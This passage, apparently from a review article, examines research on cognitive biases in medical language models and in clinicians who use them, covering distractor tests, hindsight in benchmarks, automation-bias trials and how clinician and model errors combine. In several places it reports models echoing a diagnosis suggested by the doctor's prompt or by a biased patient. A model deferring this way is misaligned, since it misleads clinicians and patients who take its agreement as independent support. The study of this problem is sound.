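Cai and colleagues also tested whether the added sentences lowered accuracy because of their meaning or their length. When they replaced every character of those sentences with blank space, Llama's accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 38.9% for the original cases and 29.5% with the sentences included. The meaning of the sentences therefore caused the drop. Even one irrelevant sentence lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.5 points. If a suggested diagnosis lowered a similar model's accuracy by 5 points, most of that drop might come from adding an irrelevant sentence rather than from the suggestion itself,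 so the protocol compares suggestions with a neutral sentence.

It is hard to guarantee that an added sentence is irrelevant and harmless, though. One such sentence said that a man had installed granite countertops, and Llama diagnosed scleroderma from exposure to silica, a mineral in granite. Heavy exposure to silica dust is a real risk factor for scleroderma, so the sentence had some relevance, although nothing else in the case justified the diagnosis. A clinician had checked the added sentences in 51 of the cases and found none relevant. By the same calculation as for ten cases, that result is still compatible with relevant sentences in almost 6% of the full set.

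The abbreviations had no such check, and some were hard to read. The software turned "two weeks" into "ll wks" and "temperature" into "tm", a form that clinicians rarely use. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model misunderstood the text. The p-values are also unreliable. They appear to be calculated as if three runs of 512 cases were 1,536 separate cases, and without pairing each original case with its altered version.

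Real clinical notes and conversations contain plenty of irrelevant material, but they seldom scatter ten remarks about hobbies between the laboratory results and the physical examination. When Cai and colleagues grouped all ten sentences together, as a note might under "social history", Llama's accuracy fell by 6 points, to 32.9%, instead of by more than 9. The experiment also measures general distraction rather than a pull towards a particular diagnosis, so it can't identify a cognitive bias by itself.

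### Cases written with hindsight

Test cases drawn from real patients instead of exam questions can be easier to diagnose than the patients were on arrival. Researchers often build these cases from discharge summaries, which clinicians write after they know the diagnosis. If a man with chest pain turned out to have had a heart attack, the summary might stress his blood pressure and leave out that his ribs were sore after lifting boxes.

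Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier it is for models to diagnose a patient from some texts than from others. Using the records of emergency admissions to a US hospital, they gave four models different texts about the same admission for each of 1,053 patients, and asked for the most likely of 50 groups of diagnoses. On average, the models were right 25.4% of the time when they read what the triage nurse had recorded on arrival plus the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% when they read a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% when they read the history from the discharge summary.

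Benchmark builders usually try to prevent this by removing the name of the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues removed it from all the texts, and the gaps did not shrink. Other words can be just as revealing, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the triage record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the style of the text was not the main cause either.

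Some of the gap comes from missing notes rather than hindsight. Many details in a discharge summary come from the doctor's conversation with the patient on arrival, but the database has no notes written at the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Six models that could order examinations also scored higher with the benchmark summaries, by 7.2 points on average, but their ranking hardly changed. Scores based on these summaries may therefore overstate how well models diagnose but still show which model is better.

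In a test for bias, hindsight affects both versions of a case equally, so it does not create a false difference between them. But it can hide a real difference by making cases so easy that the model is nearly certain of the diagnosis, and a suggestible model may then look robust. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded at presentation, or reporting the model's score on that information alongside its main score.

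The records are also limited to patients whom the hospital admitted. This matters for chest pain, where a model's most dangerous mistake might be to send someone home. To test that decision on real patients, researchers would have to save the notes as doctors write them, include the people who go home, and find out what happened to them over the following month.

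## Whether the comparison with clinicians is fair, and what bias does in use

Even a test on real notes would show how a model performs alone, whereas in a hospital a clinician usually decides what to do with its answer. Rodman and Zwaan argue in their editorial that researchers who measure models' biases are therefore often asking the wrong question. They think knowing whether a model commits a particular fallacy reveals little about whether it helps a clinician care for patients.

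Similar errors can have different causes. A doctor's bias can involve emotion and context, while a model's reflects statistical associations in text, so nobody can assume a model shares a bias just because doctors have it. GPT-4, for example, ignored the look-alike cases that misled residents. But the cause makes no difference to a patient who gets different advice because a note gives death rates instead of survival rates. It matters mainly to someone trying to fix the problem, since a shorter shift may help a tired doctor but can't help a model.

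Rodman and Zwaan also defend heuristics, the quick rules that experienced clinicians rely on. A family doctor who assumes that a winter cough is a viral infection will usually be right and will spare many people an X-ray. But a shortcut only works if its cue is informative. This defence could cover a model that suggests malaria when a patient has been to Nigeria, but not one that recommends a different aneurysm operation because the question is written in the patient's voice. Shortcuts also save doctors time, which matters less for a model that reads a whole note in seconds.

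Their objection to vignettes is harder to answer. Researchers often write a vignette to lure the reader into an error, so the result shows that the error is possible, not how often it happens. (Reviewers also tend to attach bias labels only after a diagnosis has turned out wrong.) Frequency can change which biases deserve attention:

extra errors per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × share of notes with the cue × rise in the error rate

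If a confident wrong suggestion raised the error rate by 30 percentage points but appeared in 2% of notes, it would cause 6 extra errors per 1,000 patients. A turn of phrase that raised the error rate by only 3 points but appeared in 40% of notes would cause 12.

Much of the evidence about doctors' biases also comes from vignettes, so the same objection applies to them and is no reason to excuse the model when both have read the same vignette. The evidence on doctors goes further, though, because Ly found traces of two biases in hospital records. Narayan and colleagues came closer to this kind of evidence for models by using real patients' records, but they wrote the misleading versions themselves.

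Rodman and Zwaan mainly argue that researchers should compare clinicians working with a model to clinicians working alone. People benefit from second opinions even though the colleagues who give them are fallible. A model might properly account for how common a disease is in the population while the clinician adjusts for local circumstances, and a mismatch between their conclusions could lead the clinician to reconsider.

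Comparing physicians who have a language model with physicians who don't is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, but it can't show why the model did or didn't help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who could use it had failed to benefit from good advice.

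Patients sometimes use a model without a clinician's help. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, describes patients who link their health records to ChatGPT. If such a patient asks whether to go to hospital, the model's answer may be the only advice they get before deciding. For these cases, it is realistic to test the model without a clinician, preferably with patients who have their own beliefs about what is wrong.

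### Accuracy and bias

A model can be very accurate and still be biased. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, each model's accuracy differed by at most 6 points between ordinary exam questions and conversations with a balanced patient. Neither score predicted how far accuracy would fall when the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Mini did about equally well with balanced patients, but GPT-4o-Mini's accuracy fell three times as far as Gemini's with biased ones.

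The same distinction matters for a widely reported comparison of models with physicians. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published six experiments in the journal *Science*, with Rodman among the senior authors. Most of them tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but the emergency department experiment used its successor, o1. The model and two attending physicians read the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital and listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists and could seldom tell which came from a person. The percentages of lists with the exact diagnosis or a very close one were:

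| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was ahead of the two physicians by 9 and 13 patients. By admission, it led the better physician by two patients, a negligible difference, especially since the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

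The abstract's claim that o1-preview outperformed physicians in all experiments is too sweeping. On five cases about managing patients, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. But its leads on six diagnostic cases and in listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were not statistically significant.

The physicians in the comparison also lost some of their usual advantages because they had only text. Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that a doctor in the room can hear the hesitation in a patient's voice. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

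The emergency experiment did not test for presentation effects, because it did not compare different versions of the same record. Suppose o1 is right about 75% of patients when the triage note opens with the main symptom, and 59% when it opens with past illnesses. It would average 67% and be more accurate than both physicians even with the worse version. But changing the order would change whether at least 16 in every 100 patients got the right diagnosis. A physician who was right about the same 50% of patients in either order would be less accurate than o1 but have no presentation effect.

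For a single decision, a patient should prefer the more accurate adviser. The model's bias still matters, because removing it could raise accuracy and because the errors it causes may repeatedly affect the same people. A model influenced by stigmatising language could be very accurate on average and still fail patients whose doctors write about them with suspicion. Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, similarly criticises the *Science* study for not examining whether o1's errors are concentrated among groups such as older patients or people who do not speak English.

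### When the model's advice is wrong

A clinician who can recognise bad advice may stop a biased answer from reaching the patient. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's recommendation. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

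Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of these errors. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is usually fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

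Physicians with unaltered advice had an average diagnostic score of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The harm in the three altered cases was probably greater. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the altered ones, where it would have been about 23 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians did so.

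However, every physician in this trial could consult the model, so the trial does not show that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Some of the difference between the groups may exist because correct advice helped one of them. An earlier experiment did compare biased advice with no advice. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure 11.3 points less accurately when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked alone. That AI was not a chatbot, and it explained its predictions to some clinicians by showing which parts of a chest X-ray it had used. According to Healthcare Dive, an unbiased version improved their accuracy, and more so with explanations, but explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased one.

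Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When they were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first 10 suggestions were weaker grounds for trust than they may have seemed, since a system that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get 10 in a row right about 6% of the time.

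Other physicians have resisted bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while other participants' accuracy fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Clinicians may therefore either catch a model's errors or adopt them, and patients using a model alone may be more exposed to those errors than either group of doctors.

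Average scores cannot show how often clinicians defer to a model. In an earlier study that used the same management cases as Brodeur and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42% and physicians without it scored 34%. Xing suggests that the physicians may have deferred to the model without realising it. But two people can get the same score while disagreeing on many questions, and in the 2024 trial, physicians with a model scored close to those without one even though the model alone did much better. Researchers need to record each physician's answer before and after the model's advice to see what changed.

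### Learning from patients after a wrong classification

Wrong advice can also distort what doctors learn from later patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A fictitious AI, not a language model, had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then saw whether the patient recovered.

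The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
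| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels were partly self-fulfilling. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, because fewer of the "less sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries would see apparent support for the AI. The physician would have to compare only the treated patients to see that the recovery rate was 70% in both groups.

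The second experiment suggests that the apparent accuracy of the 51.0 rating was luck, because physicians gave nearly the same rating, 47.2, to a drug that did nothing. On average, they had left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway, so they had evidence that the drug was unnecessary.

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the label at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients, but they then failed to revise their view. Vinas and colleagues had no group with labels from a human, so the experiments do not show that the physicians trusted the label because it came from an AI. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not present the label as AI-based. In practice, doctors also have histories, examinations and test results, any of which might expose a wrong label sooner.

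### When errors cancel and when they add up

According to Seugling's newsletter, a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that clinicians' and chatbots' reasoning errors "stack" rather than cancel out. Whether they stack depends on the direction of the errors and on whether one causes the other.

Suppose the correct odds of a pulmonary embolism are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A doctor who saw an embolism last week doubles the odds to 1 to 2. Suppose also that both the doctor's bias and the model's affect the doctor's final judgement. If the model's bias halves the odds, they return to 1 to 4. If it doubles them again, they become 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

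Errors can also add up when the model's answer simply follows the doctor's opinion. If the doctor types "suspected embolism" into the prompt and the model's output supports that diagnosis as a result, the doctor may mistake the agreement for independent support and become more confident without any new information about the patient.

Even without such an exchange, the benefit of a second opinion depends on how often the two are wrong about the same patients. Let *g* be the share of correct advice that a clinician accepts when their own diagnosis is wrong, and *h* the share of wrong advice that they accept when their own diagnosis is right:

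final accuracy = both right + g × only model right + (1 − h) × only clinician right

Suppose the clinician and the model are each right about 80% of patients, and the clinician accepts 70% of the good corrections and 30% of the bad ones:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 76% |
| Only the model right | 16% | 4% |
| Only the clinician right | 16% | 4% |
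| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Final accuracy | 86.4% | 81.6% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but it adds 6.4 points in one and only 1.6 in the other. If the clinician accepted good and bad advice equally often, the model would add nothing in either. Complementary biases therefore help only if the clinician can at least sometimes tell which of two conflicting diagnoses is better.

When a clinician and a model are wrong in the same way, no disagreement prompts the clinician to look again. The wrong diagnosis then enters the patient's record, where the next doctor may treat it as established and the next model will receive it as part of the case. Asking another model may not help, because the models in the triage experiments agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

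Besides withholding their own diagnosis from the model, clinicians can keep some of their errors separate from the model's by writing down their diagnosis before they see the model's. Vinas and colleagues note that most real systems give their recommendation before the user decides. The order matters if the model is meant to spot when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction, which Rodman described to Narang as the most obvious use. A model that takes its diagnosis from the doctor's note cannot do this. But separating the two opinions does not remove errors that the doctor and the model both learned from the same outdated textbook. Finding those errors requires checking against current evidence or the patient's eventual outcome.
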